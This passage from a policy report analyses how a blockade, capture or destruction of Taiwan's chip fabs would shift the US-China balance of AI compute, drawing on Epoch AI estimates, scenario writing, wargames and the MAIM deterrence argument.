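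If the cutoff came at the end of 2030, both sides would have had four more years to grow. Even if US-aligned developers added no more each year than they did in 2026, they would have nearly 150 million H100-equivalents by then. China would need about eight years to close that gap at 15 million a year, or about three years if it could keep doubling its output. Europe 2031, which expects American growth to continue, assumes that China's share of the world's compute will rise from 11 to about 15 percent by 2031. In a later war, China would therefore have more production to fall back on but also more American compute to overtake.

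### Pooling

A country's total doesn't show how much compute one AI project can use. American compute is spread over many companies, and a lot of it runs advertising systems, cloud services and smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic probably used over 1 million. These two, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were the five American developers with the most compute, and together they probably used less than half of the world's total. The Chinese mainland had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents in all, so if the Chinese government had put all of its chips into one project, that project would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI.

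*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027), uses this point to explain why it expects China to be only three to six months behind despite having a fifth of America's compute. It predicts that the leading American project will use 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute and a centralized Chinese project 10 percent. It calls this assumption conservative because it has China pooling almost all of its compute by 2027 while America pools hardly any.

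China may not be able to do this quickly. Much of its compute is smuggled Nvidia chips, which are scattered among many buyers and don't work easily with Huawei's. Its biggest sites are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

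Pooling would become much more valuable to America after a cutoff. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, to nearly 7 million H100-equivalents, twice China's likely total at the end of the year. In the optimistic forecast above, China would pass that 7 million during 2029. But OpenAI could keep growing without newly made chips by taking over other companies' existing ones. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

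OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they could get most of the rest, their compute could grow about fourfold, as much as it normally does in a year. Other users would have to give up their chips, and prices would rise sharply unless the government allocated the compute itself, which would be simple to organize because five American companies own most of the chips. A cutoff would therefore hurt ordinary American users of AI well before it stopped the leading labs from growing.

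### Better algorithms

AI developers also make progress by finding better algorithms, which let them do more with the same chips. AI 2027 attributes about half of past progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. As Epoch AI points out, companies can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute, so American AI would still improve without new chips.

Better algorithms could favour either side. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so the side with more of it should find more improvements. But a new algorithm is far easier to copy than a fab, and the side that is behind can gain from reading the other's papers or stealing its models. The LessWrong post makes an extreme assumption about theft, but even occasional copying would make the gap in AI capabilities smaller than the gap in compute.

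If progress rises with the square root of compute, as in one version of the post's simulation, the change in the ratio also matters less. America would progress about 4 times as fast as China with a 16 to 1 lead in compute, and about 3.4 times as fast with an 11 to 1 lead. Losing the fabs would then slow both countries down but change their relative speeds only a little.

### Damage outside Taiwan

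A war could also destroy installed chips, or fabs in the United States and China. To erase the American lead by attacking data centres alone, China would have to disable more than 90% of American AI compute while keeping all of its own. Temporary damage could still matter a great deal if it came at a critical moment. A few very large sites also hold a growing share of American compute.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers what would happen if the fighting spread to fabs in mainland China and the United States. China might disable American fabs, perhaps through cyberattacks, and the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones. Hardly anybody would then be making AI chips, and the essay suggests America might have the advantage because of its larger stock. In the model, both flows would be zero and the ratio would stay at about 13 to 1. This gives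 China a reason to keep the war away from chip factories outside Taiwan, because it can catch up only if its own fabs keep working.

### How soon decisive AI arrives

How much this matters depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries. If that happens within a year or two of the cutoff, both sides will have to build that AI mostly with chips they already own, and America has many more of them. *Why America Wins* concluded that China couldn't make its own chips quickly enough to matter by 2027. If decisive AI is five or ten years away, most of the chips owned in 2026 will have worn out, and the country that can make more chips will have the advantage.

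A cutoff would also affect when decisive AI could be built. The compute used to train the largest models has been growing four- or fivefold each year, and American labs could keep up that pace for only about a year by taking chips from other users. If decisive AI needs ten times as much compute as the whole world had in 2026, neither country could build it without making many new chips. America's existing lead would then matter less than how soon it could package chips in Arizona and how soon China could make enough memory.

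## Would captured fabs give China enough to justify destroying them?

So far in this report, a cutoff has meant that nobody gets Taiwan's chips. If China captured the fabs and kept them running, it could get the chips that America had lost, and the American lead might disappear quickly instead of shrinking slowly. The case for destroying the fabs depends on how likely that is.

### The argument for destruction

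If China invaded and won, America would lose its supply of Taiwanese chips whether or not the fabs were destroyed. But if China captured the fabs and ran them at full output, it would get about 26 million H100-equivalents a year, some fifty times what it could make for itself during a war, and would overtake America in under two years.

Captured fabs could matter even if China ran them badly. A tenth of their earlier output would be 2.6 million a year, about five times what China could make alone. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on Taiwan's options, Yadav and Reason warn that control of TSMC could free Chinese AI from its compute limits and perhaps let it surpass America's.

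Yadav and Reason point out that all this assumes skilled engineers would keep working after the conquest and foreign supplies would keep arriving.

### What a captured fab would need

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in August 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would make its factories "not operable". The claim is plausible, though he had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes TSMC as combining inputs from many American-allied countries. It makes chips designed with American or British software, using Dutch lithography machines and mostly Japanese chemicals.

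Nobody has ever captured an advanced fab, so the times in this table are rough guesses.

| What the fab needs | Main source | How long it could run without it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and technicians | Taiwan | Hours to days |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Weeks, for finished AI chips |
| Chemicals and materials | Japan | A few weeks to a few months |
| Tool service and spare parts | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Several months to a year, with falling output |
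| New chip designs | United States | A year or more, using masks already in Taiwan |
| Design software | United States, Britain | Indefinitely, for existing chips |

To run captured fabs, China would need workers most urgently. Yadav and Reason say that ASML's machines might not work properly for even a day unattended. TSMC has about 73,000 employees, far too many to evacuate, and a quick Chinese victory would trap most of them on the island. China would then have to get them to work well. Collins and Erickson think that some might refuse to work for a Chinese-controlled company or secretly damage equipment, and that even "quiet quitting" could ruin the fabs' output.

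Carelessness is a bigger problem in a chip factory than in most workplaces because a wafer goes through about 1,000 steps. If each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of wafers survive. If carelessness lowers that rate to 99.9 percent, only 37 percent survive.

Eric Breckenfeld, in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, concludes that China could destroy Taiwan's capabilities but never own them. He expects the island's value to the chip industry to fall to "almost nothing" under an occupation. That seems too strong, because people in occupied countries usually go back to work to feed their families. Hassan Khan, the other guest, thought many Taiwanese would find it very hard to leave. But the foreign engineers at TSMC's fabs, including teams from ASML and the American toolmaker Applied Materials, would probably go home, and Breckenfeld doubts that ASML would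 keep sending people after an invasion.

The Council on Foreign Relations considers destruction unnecessary because the fabs depend on foreign servicing. They rely on ASML and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, but the council doesn't estimate how soon production would fail without their help. TSMC's technicians could presumably do routine maintenance and take parts from idle machines, so output would probably decline over months rather than stop at once.

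Chemicals could run out sooner. China could send some of SMIC's supply, but that would leave SMIC with less. TSMC's newest processes also need light-sensitive coatings made for EUV light, which SMIC doesn't use.

Designs would be less of a problem at first, because the masks for Nvidia's and Google's chips are already in Taiwan and China could keep printing those chips without permission. Chinese companies know how to use Nvidia chips because they have bought and smuggled so many. Moving Huawei's newest designs to TSMC's processes would take much longer, as any move between foundries does.

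Taiwan News points out that the packaging and testing companies would also have to restart along with the fabs, and that fighting could damage any of these plants or fill their clean rooms with dust. By the time everything worked again, Samsung or Intel might have better technology than TSMC.

### Dies without memory

The captured fabs would also mostly give China logic dies, but its AI chip production has a much greater shortage of memory. Samsung and SK Hynix would be very unlikely to send high-bandwidth memory to an occupied Taiwan.

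China can make enough of its own memory, including the slower kind, for about 990,000 Huawei chips in 2026. If it paired all of that memory with TSMC dies, and the better dies doubled each chip's computing power, China would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year instead of 500,000. This would be a fiftieth of what the fabs produce for America, and much of the extra computing power would go unused while the processors waited for data.

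Micron makes some of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan, and a working Micron plant might be more useful to China than another logic fab. It would also need foreign tools, chemicals and willing engineers, though.

China could also seize the chips and memory in Taiwan on the day of the conquest. About 8 million H100-equivalents are in production for America at any time, and about half of them already have their memory or are about to get it. If all of those were still in Taiwan, China could gain as many as 4 million H100-equivalents, more than its entire stock.

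The real number would probably be much lower. Many finished chips leave Taiwan quickly for server factories elsewhere, and their owners would try to ship the rest out if war seemed likely. China would also have to test the chips and build servers for them. But this stock could be worth more than several years of poor production from the fabs, and destroying the fabs wouldn't destroy chips stored in a warehouse. America could reduce what China might capture, at almost no cost, by keeping as few finished chips and memory stacks in Taiwan as possible.

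### Would the allies keep withholding supplies?

The fabs would remain useless to China only if America, Japan and the Netherlands kept refusing to help. Yadav and Reason doubt that sanctions would last. They point out that Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Thailand didn't join the sanctions on Russia, and that China can retaliate much more painfully than Russia could. For example, China might seize some of the roughly $2.1 trillion of foreign direct investment in the country or stop paying its foreign debts.

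This is a good argument about general sanctions but a weaker one about chipmaking, because Turkey and Thailand don't make lithography machines. A handful of companies in three or four countries supply the most important equipment. Those countries' governments have been restricting sales to China for years and would have even more reason to do so after an invasion.

Some supplies would surely get through, since smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China. But spare parts and chemicals would be harder to smuggle in the right amounts. Any buyer can use a chip, whereas a fab needs hundreds of specific products, some of which spoil, and running out of one can stop a whole production line.

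### What China could salvage

Even if the fabs never ran again, China could take their machines apart. Yadav and Reason say that TSMC owns half of all ASML machines, which is probably true only of the EUV ones. Taiwan's fabs contain many complete sets of the Zeiss optics that China's EUV project has found hardest to copy. Chinese engineers could study the optics or try to rebuild whole machines on the mainland.

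Installing a captured EUV machine would take years, because the machine is extremely sensitive and ASML wouldn't help. China could use the older DUV machines sooner, because SMIC already knows how to run them. Parts from the DUV machines, and from the other American and Japanese tools, could keep SMIC's own lines running through a long embargo.

TSMC's packaging plants might be the most useful source of equipment. Their machines thin wafers and bond chips, and Chinese memory makers need similar machines to produce more high-bandwidth memory, which is China's worst shortage. The captured equipment could help ease that shortage even if it never made another TSMC chip.

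China could also gain expertise. Yadav and Reason suggest that SMIC's specialists might be able to replace some of the people who escaped. The staff who stayed could teach SMIC how TSMC gets so many working dies from each wafer. The Truman Project, in an essay on protecting Taiwan's chip engineers, calls them, not just the fabs, the industry's "decisive bottleneck."

Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, compare gaining TSMC's engineers to Operation Paperclip, which brought more than 1,600 German rocket specialists to America after the Second World War. The US Army estimated that they advanced American rocketry by ten years. The comparison probably exaggerates what China could expect from an invasion, because the Germans joined a country that could build or buy whatever they needed, while TSMC's engineers would be teaching people who couldn't buy the machines the engineers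 were used to. Some of their knowledge would still be useful, such as how to find the cause of defects or print fine patterns with DUV.

Salvage and know-how from the fabs would help China little in the first year or two, when it would still be short of memory. They could matter a lot by 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as much as optimists expect, because better logic dies would let China get more computing from each set of memory. Evacuating key engineers, unlike destroying the buildings, would deny China much of this know-how.

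### Four end states

The table below shows each side's compute after two years, in millions of H100-equivalents, based on central estimates of its stock and yearly supply. If China captures the fabs, the low end of its range is an extra 0.5 million a year, because China has only its own memory. At the high end, the fabs reach a tenth of their earlier output, which would require a lot of foreign memory. The table excludes any finished chips that China seized.

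| What happens to the fabs | US-aligned | China | US lead | Can America get them back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact and supplying America | 96 | 6 | 16 to 1 | It hasn't lost them |
| Intact but blockaded | 49 | 4.3 | 11 to 1 | Yes, if the blockade ends |
| Captured and partly running | 49 | 5.3–9.5 | 5 to 1 up to 9 to 1 | Perhaps, by treaty or reconquest |
| Destroyed | 49 | 4.3 | 11 to 1 | No |

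Destroying the fabs, rather than letting China capture them, would only deny China 1 million to 5 million H100-equivalents over the two years, plus whatever it could have salvaged. To catch up with America within three years, China would need to run the fabs at about 60 percent of their earlier AI output, and memory constraints alone make that very unlikely.

A smaller gain could still matter, because China would start with so little compute. At the high end of the range, the captured fabs would more than double China's compute and cut the American lead from 11:1 to about 5:1.

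One reason not to destroy the fabs is that America might recover them. A blockade could end, an invasion could fail after early successes, or a peace treaty could restore the supply. If America got the fabs back for the second of the two years, it would have about 72 million H100-equivalents instead of 49 million, and its lead would be about 17 to 1.

For an American president who cared only about the expected size of the lead, leaving the fabs intact would be better than destroying them if the chance of recovering them was above about 30 percent, assuming Chinese memory would limit the output of captured fabs. If captured fabs could reach a tenth of their earlier output, the threshold would be just over 50 percent. The real thresholds are higher, because these figures optimistically assume that recovered fabs would return immediately to full output.

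By the time Chinese troops were approaching the fabs, the chance of recovery might be well below either threshold, and destruction would look better. But America could first withdraw the foreign engineers, stop the supplies and evacuate key Taiwanese staff. If those measures kept the fabs idle, they would be worth little to China, and the threshold would fall to almost zero. The measures would also be easier to reverse than demolition, though some evacuated engineers might never return. Yadav and Reason likewise prefer disabling key equipment to demolishing the fabs, but only as a last resort, because disabling it early would cripple Taiwan's industry in a war Taiwan might still win.

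Yadav and Reason also worry that destroying the fabs would weaken America's reasons for fighting to free Taiwan. If so, destroying the fabs would also reduce the chance of recovering the island.

### A takeover by agreement

China would get much more from the fabs if it acquired them without a war. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson imagine China surrounding Taiwan with military exercises in 2027. Shipping companies stay away, food and fuel run low, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state-backed investors then offer to buy 51 percent of the company. If Taiwan accepts, China promises to protect all traffic to the island, and if it refuses, the exercises may continue for months.

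In this case the fabs would be undamaged and fully staffed, and the hardest question would be whether foreign suppliers kept serving them. Collins and Erickson think they might, because a company that cut off TSMC would also cut off its own country's chips. America's threats of sanctions would also be less convincing if it had failed to keep the sea lanes open. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says in Rest of World's *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* that a serious disruption would cause the biggest economic shock since the Second World War. Governments would face great pressure to accept almost any arrangement that kept the chips coming.

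America and its allies would still have leverage, because they could stop the fabs by withholding service and chemicals. China could stop chip deliveries. Collins and Erickson call this a standoff based on mutually assured economic destruction. America would risk more AI compute, though. If the fabs stopped, it would lose about 26 million H100-equivalents a year, while China would lose only the share it had just acquired. China could therefore hold out longer, unless the damage to the rest of its economy forced it to give way.

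China would probably keep selling some chips to America. Collins and Erickson expect it to use chips as both a reward and a threat. It might sell to companies that shared their technology, reserve the best chips for Chinese firms, or keep supplying America so that American buyers would lobby against a confrontation.

Suppose China took a quarter of Taiwan's AI chips and let America buy the rest. After two years, America would have about 83 million H100-equivalents and China about 18 million. America would have far more compute than if the fabs had been destroyed, but its lead over China would be less than 5 to 1 instead of 11 to 1. An American government that wanted AI for medicine and economic growth might accept this split, while one that thought it was in a race for military dominance might prefer that the fabs be destroyed.

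Collins and Erickson consider this takeover unlikely and suggest ways to make it harder. Taiwan's government could take a "golden share" that let it veto a sale. American authorities could refuse to recognise a forced purchase, and American investors own a large part of TSMC's stock. These measures would help against a hostile buyer, but much less if Taiwan's government itself had agreed to the deal to end a blockade.

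### Hugh White's prediction

The Australian strategist Hugh White expects something similar. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he argued that America is already giving up its leading position in East Asia and wouldn't fight a war over Taiwan that it couldn't win and that might turn nuclear. He thinks a blockade is more likely than an invasion, because China could simply announce that ships and aircraft may reach Taiwan only from China. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised Taiwan's importance for AI chips, White said the "smart thing" for America would be to destroy the fabs rather than defend the island. Wiblin thought America could probably disable them electronically, but gave no evidence.

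White made these remarks separately, but together they suggest a blockade that ends in Taiwan's submission, with America wrecking the fabs as it withdraws. Destruction would deny China the most in this situation, because the staff and machines would still be there. America would have little hope of recovering them after it withdrew.

Destroying the fabs to avoid a war would also risk starting one, because China would probably treat the strike as an attack on its own territory. America would be attacking factories full of Taiwanese workers on an island that nobody had invaded. If it was willing to give up its own supply of Taiwanese chips to keep them from China, it could instead withhold the tools and chemicals the fabs need, with much less danger. Its allies would have to cooperate, but they would be far more likely to join an embargo than to forgive a bombing.

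White himself thinks that denying China the fabs would be "a very temporary victory", because China would go on building its own. Wiblin replied that losing access to chips had hurt China badly, though the effect would fade over five to fifteen years. A temporary victory could be enough if decisive AI arrived during that time. But if it arrived within a year or two, China would hardly have got the captured fabs working, and destroying them would have made little difference. Destruction would matter most if decisive AI came several years after the war, when China had learned to run the captured fabs but hadn't yet built an equivalent industry at home.

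## Could China gain by stopping Taiwan's chip output itself?

America might destroy Taiwan's fabs to keep China from using them. China could have its own reason to stop their output, because American AI depends on Taiwan's chips much more than Chinese AI does. China could gain by slowing American AI even if it never got any chips from a captured fab.

### The levelling argument

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, give a full version of this argument. They start from the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan is safer because an attack would disrupt chip supplies that everyone needs, including China. They think the shield is weakening, for these reasons:

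1. American export controls have cut off much of China's access to the best Taiwanese chips, so China has less to lose if production stops.
2. America's lead in AI is narrow and depends largely on its own access to those chips.
3. Chinese leaders may come to fear that America is about to gain an AI advantage they could never overcome.
4. They would then look for ways to slow American AI, just as America has tried to slow theirs, and stopping Taiwan's chips would do that.
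5. The attack would do less damage once America could make enough chips at home, so China would have a reason to act before then.

A shortage of chips has already held back Chinese AI companies. The head of Huawei's cloud business said in 2024 that nobody would deny China's computing power was limited. DeepSeek's chief executive called access to advanced chips his company's biggest challenge, and the company later delayed a model because it lacked compute. Chinese leaders might reasonably expect that stopping Taiwan's output would cause a much worse shortage and hurt American labs too.

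Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also point to China's 2025 export controls on rare earth metals and magnets as a sign that it is increasingly willing to attack American supply chains. This is weak evidence of what China would do in a war, because a government can lift an export control whenever it likes.

China could delay the growth of American compute by stopping Taiwan's chip output, but it would remain far behind. Two years after a cutoff at the end of 2026, America would still have about 11 times as much compute as China. If American supply kept growing at its recent rate, US-aligned developers would have about 270 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. After a cutoff, they would have about 49 million, less than a fifth as much.

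A delay would help China only if decisive AI needed more compute than America already had. China would also need to use the time to build up its own chip industry. Otherwise America would replace the lost fabs after a few years and still be ahead.

How China stopped the chips would matter too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mostly have in mind a military campaign that would both bring Taiwan under Beijing's control and cut America off from the chips. Missile strikes on the fabs, which Thompson has suggested, could cut America off without a conquest, but they would wreck the most valuable industry on an island that Beijing wants to govern.

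A blockade would be less final, but China could bargain with it. For example, it could offer to let the chips out if America ended its export controls. If America agreed, China might gain compute, which a permanent cutoff would not give it.

### Is the window closing?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that America will have meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They see the years until then as a shrinking window for China. That period includes Xi Jinping's 2027 deadline for China's military to be ready to invade Taiwan, a late-2027 Communist Party congress that may be his last as leader, and presidential elections in both America and Taiwan in 2028.

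These dates are weak evidence of whether China will attack. An order to be ready isn't a decision to go to war, and Mickle reports that many defence planners doubt China could move as early as 2027.

China also has less reason to hurry than the argument suggests. TSMC plans to build more plants in Taiwan than abroad, so America's dependence on Taiwan should shrink slowly. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the American plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. If she is right, China will still be able to deny the United States compute at that stage by stopping Taiwan's output.

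China's own chip production should grow, so the country could make much better use of a delay in 2030 than in 2027. A Chinese leader who thought decisive AI was ten years away should therefore wait, while one who thought it was three years away might feel he had to act soon.

Waiting might also make America less likely to fight. Goldstein (2026), in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's fabs in Taiwan can't justify war with a nuclear-armed China that is highly motivated to win. He worries that TSMC's huge investment in America will draw America into defending Taiwan. But the investment could instead make America less willing to defend Taiwan, because it would need the island's fabs less. If Beijing expected that, it could wait for American support to weaken and avoid fighting America, the most dangerous part of a war over Taiwan.

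### Taiwan in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which Chinese leaders have this debate. In mid-2026, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, from smuggled, older and domestic chips, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind America's OpenBrain. China's leader begins to nationalise AI research, and other Party members discuss a blockade or full invasion of Taiwan to neutralise the West's chip advantage.

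China tries theft first, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model. The American president responds by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

By August, China has 10 percent of the world's compute and American companies have 70 percent. AI speeds up research about 10-fold in China and 25-fold in America. Hawks in Beijing now urge action against Taiwan, which still supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips, while doves would rather try to steal another AI model. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

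On the story's own timetable, the hawks are too late to slow OpenBrain much by cutting off Taiwan's chips. In one of its two endings, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and chips already in production could keep reaching America until nearly then, up to four months after an August attack. The White House also has a contingency plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American rivals, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent.

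An attack in mid-2026 would have had more than a year to take effect, but Chinese leaders had much less reason to panic then. The levelling strategy has the same problem outside the story. By the time America is obviously about to win, cutting off its new chips may no longer help, so China would have to start a war earlier, based on a forecast that America would win.

The scenario in *AI 2027* is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders would do. *AI 2027* says that it aims for predictive accuracy and doesn't recommend anything, but that its forecast for 2027 is much less grounded than its forecast for 2025 and 2026. The debates it describes in Beijing are guesses. Still, it is plausible that China would try theft before war, since stealing a model would help it immediately and bring much smaller losses than war.

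A commenter on the online post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked for a new version of the scenario's compute forecast, and thought China could end up with about as much compute as America by cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan. But in the scenario's August 2027, American companies already have seven times as much compute as China and would keep their installed chips, so parity wouldn't follow.

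In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, another fictional scenario, China invades in late 2026 partly to gain a short-term lead in compute. The plan fails because TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. If China had only wanted to slow America down, that destruction would have achieved its goal. Threatening to destroy the fabs might therefore deter a Chinese leader who wanted to use them, but would encourage one whose aim was to deprive America of them.

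### Giving China a stake in TSMC again

Thompson's answer is to make China depend on Taiwan's chips again. In his February 2025 Stratechery article, *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he argues that chip controls have made China less dependent on Taiwan while America has become more dependent. He warned of this in 2020, when the first Trump administration barred Huawei from TSMC.

He also thinks the controls could make China less willing to wait. China has had good reason to put off a war because its military and industrial position has been improving every year. But if America is about to develop militarily important AI and China can't get the chips to do the same, moving sooner may be more prudent.

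Thompson would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei order its own designs from TSMC. He would also close the loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment, so that SMIC couldn't replace TSMC. China would then lose much more from a war. America would use the time to subsidise Intel's foundry business and new domestic fabs for older kinds of chips. Thompson admits that he finds some of his proposals distasteful or even dangerous.

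One objection to selling China the chips is that it would make China's AI much stronger. Thompson concedes that it would "unleash China in terms of AI", but he thinks DeepSeek's success is a reason to doubt that America can cut China off completely.

America might lose more of its compute lead by selling chips to China than it would if China stopped Taiwan's fabs. If sales let China add a quarter as much compute each year as America, the American lead after two years of peace would be about 6 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. Without such sales, a cutoff of Taiwan's chip output would leave the lead at about 11 to 1.

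Thompson's policy looks bad if the aim is to keep the largest possible lead, but better if the aim is to avoid a war, because America would get all its chips and China would have a good reason to leave the fabs alone. Under the policy, a cutoff would increase the American lead instead of reducing it.

China could weaken this deterrent by stockpiling, as Huawei did with TSMC dies and foreign memory. It would then be risking only future deliveries.

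Beijing might also refuse the offer. Thompson expected Huawei to choose TSMC's better chips if it could, and the company probably would. But since he wrote, the Chinese government has restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, and it is considering a ban on having advanced Chinese chips made abroad. His policy would now need the cooperation of a government that is trying to rely less on foreign chips.

Tighter equipment controls, the other half of his plan, would work even if Beijing refused to buy chips. They would reduce what China could make for itself after a cutoff, so China would gain less from delaying America. But without chip sales, the controls could make China more afraid of falling behind for good.

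### Beijing's aims and beliefs

Hsiao thinks the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance for Washington more than for Beijing. Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed. They see unification as part of the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation, and Xi has tied his legacy to it. According to Hsiao, Beijing would want the island whatever its economic value.

She adds that separating China's AI industry from Taiwanese suppliers would make little sense if Xi's real aim were to seize Taiwan's fabs. This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to get chips for itself, but not against the levelling argument, because a China that had already stopped using Taiwan's chips would lose less by stopping the supply.

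Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that politics will matter most in any Chinese decision about Taiwan. They claim only that AI could add another reason to attack.

Stopping Taiwan's chip output may not gain China much if its leaders don't expect AI to be decisive soon. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say China's political system is too opaque to tell what its leaders expect, but they say Beijing may think Silicon Valley's predictions are overblown. China seems more interested in using AI in areas such as robotics than in racing to build artificial general intelligence. It is also experimenting with alternatives to large language models, including systems modelled on the brain.

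Chinese companies are also keeping up surprisingly well. Hsiao reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, unsettled Washington and Wall Street, and that most observers measure America's lead in months. China's government has little reason to start a war to catch up when its companies are only months behind with a small fraction of America's compute.

That could change quickly if the gap widened. Chinese leaders may also believe American officials such as David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who said that neither country could risk letting the other gain a decisive advantage in AI. A leader in Beijing who believed this could conclude that China was in danger. Fast progress in American labs and further controls could also push him toward that conclusion.

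### The cost of a war

A war would also be very expensive for China. At a White House briefing in the autumn of 2021, American chip executives asked why Xi would take Taiwan when doing so would damage China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told executives the invasion showed that countries would seize territory even at an economic cost. He encouraged the industry to study its dependence on Taiwan, and the Semiconductor Industry Association hired the consulting firm McKinsey to do the study.

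Mickle, who saw the confidential report, describes its estimates of what would happen if Taiwan's chips stopped:

| | Fall in economic output | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 percent | $2.5 trillion |
| China | 16 percent | $2.8 trillion |

According to the report, America's loss would be twice as large as in the 2008 recession. China's loss would be larger relative to the size of its economy, but the two losses would be fairly close in dollars because China's economy is smaller.

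McKinsey's estimate is hard to check because the report is confidential. It also predates America's broad chip controls of October 2022 and the American AI boom that followed. China now buys fewer of Taiwan's most advanced chips, while the American economy depends more on AI, so the gap between China's loss and America's may well be smaller today. China would still lose the Taiwanese chips it uses in cars, phones and factory equipment.

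The figures cover only the loss of chips. In a war, China could also lose much of its trade with the West, and it could be defeated. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mention high youth unemployment, a property crisis, and the military's corruption scandals and lack of combat experience. These are strong reasons for caution, but Sullivan's example shows why they might not be enough. Russia's leaders may also have underestimated the losses their war would bring, and China's could make the same mistake.

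The political and AI motives can be put into one inequality. Attacking looks worthwhile to Beijing if

B + (p − q) × V > C

where B is the value it places on gaining Taiwan, allowing for the chance of failure, and C is the cost of the war. The probability that America gains a decisive AI advantage is p in peace and q after a cutoff. V is how bad Beijing thinks that advantage would be for China.

Suppose Chinese leaders think that a war would cost them half a year's economic output more than Taiwan is worth to them (C − B = 0.5), and that American dominance would be as bad as losing five years' output (V = 5). A cutoff would then justify the war only if it reduced the probability of American dominance by more than 10 percentage points. Leaders who thought it would reduce that probability from 50 percent to 30 percent would have reason to attack, but leaders who already put the probability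 at 5 percent would not, because it could fall by at most 5 points.

These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could make war more likely even if Hsiao is right about Beijing's motives. The closer China already is to attacking for political reasons, the less extra incentive it would need.

### The Intelligence Rising games

Some evidence on how people weigh these motives comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the race to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024.

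Players form four teams, which usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. Teams commit to their moves before seeing what the others have done, and they can keep some moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The teams have budgets and scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power, and they work towards AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

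In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and China invaded and took over TSMC's fabs. This set Western AI companies back significantly. In some of these games, China also gained compute by getting the fabs running again. Because the players usually captured the fabs, the games are better evidence that compute could motivate an attack than that China would attack only to deny chips to America.

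The team playing China sometimes used a blockade instead. In one example, the blockade slowed American AI research and provoked a destabilizing American response, though the conflict didn't spread. Across the games, supply disruptions tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and fighting over Taiwan mattered but generally didn't decide the outcome. This fits the compute estimates, in which America keeps a large stock of chips after a cutoff.

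The games are still weak evidence about real Chinese leaders. Most took place in Britain, elsewhere in Europe or the United States, and many of the players worked on AI or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players were often less comfortable portraying China than Western countries. Someone playing Xi also faces no real risk of a recession, a failed invasion or losing power.

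The game also settles in advance whether transformative AI is coming, the question on which the levelling argument depends most. Players know from the rules that it will arrive within a few turns, whereas real Chinese leaders have to decide whether to believe in it at all. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, although they later found the pace surprisingly accurate.

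The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of the players' moves and then wrote about what they saw. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they don't say how many games count as "the most recent". If there were a dozen, a third would be only four games. It is still worrying that players who accept the premise of an AI race so often decide to attack Taiwan when the rules let them do almost anything else.

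## How does fab destruction fit into sabotage-based deterrence?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance. China would be carrying out this kind of sabotage if it stopped Taiwan's chip output to slow an American AI project it feared. But destroying Taiwan's fabs would be a poor way to stop a single project, and the threat to do it would serve China much better than America.

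### The logic of MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger every state that lacked it. The state that built it could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it didn't. Either way, other states would have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

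They worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with no humans involved. A lead of a few months might then grow into an overwhelming one.

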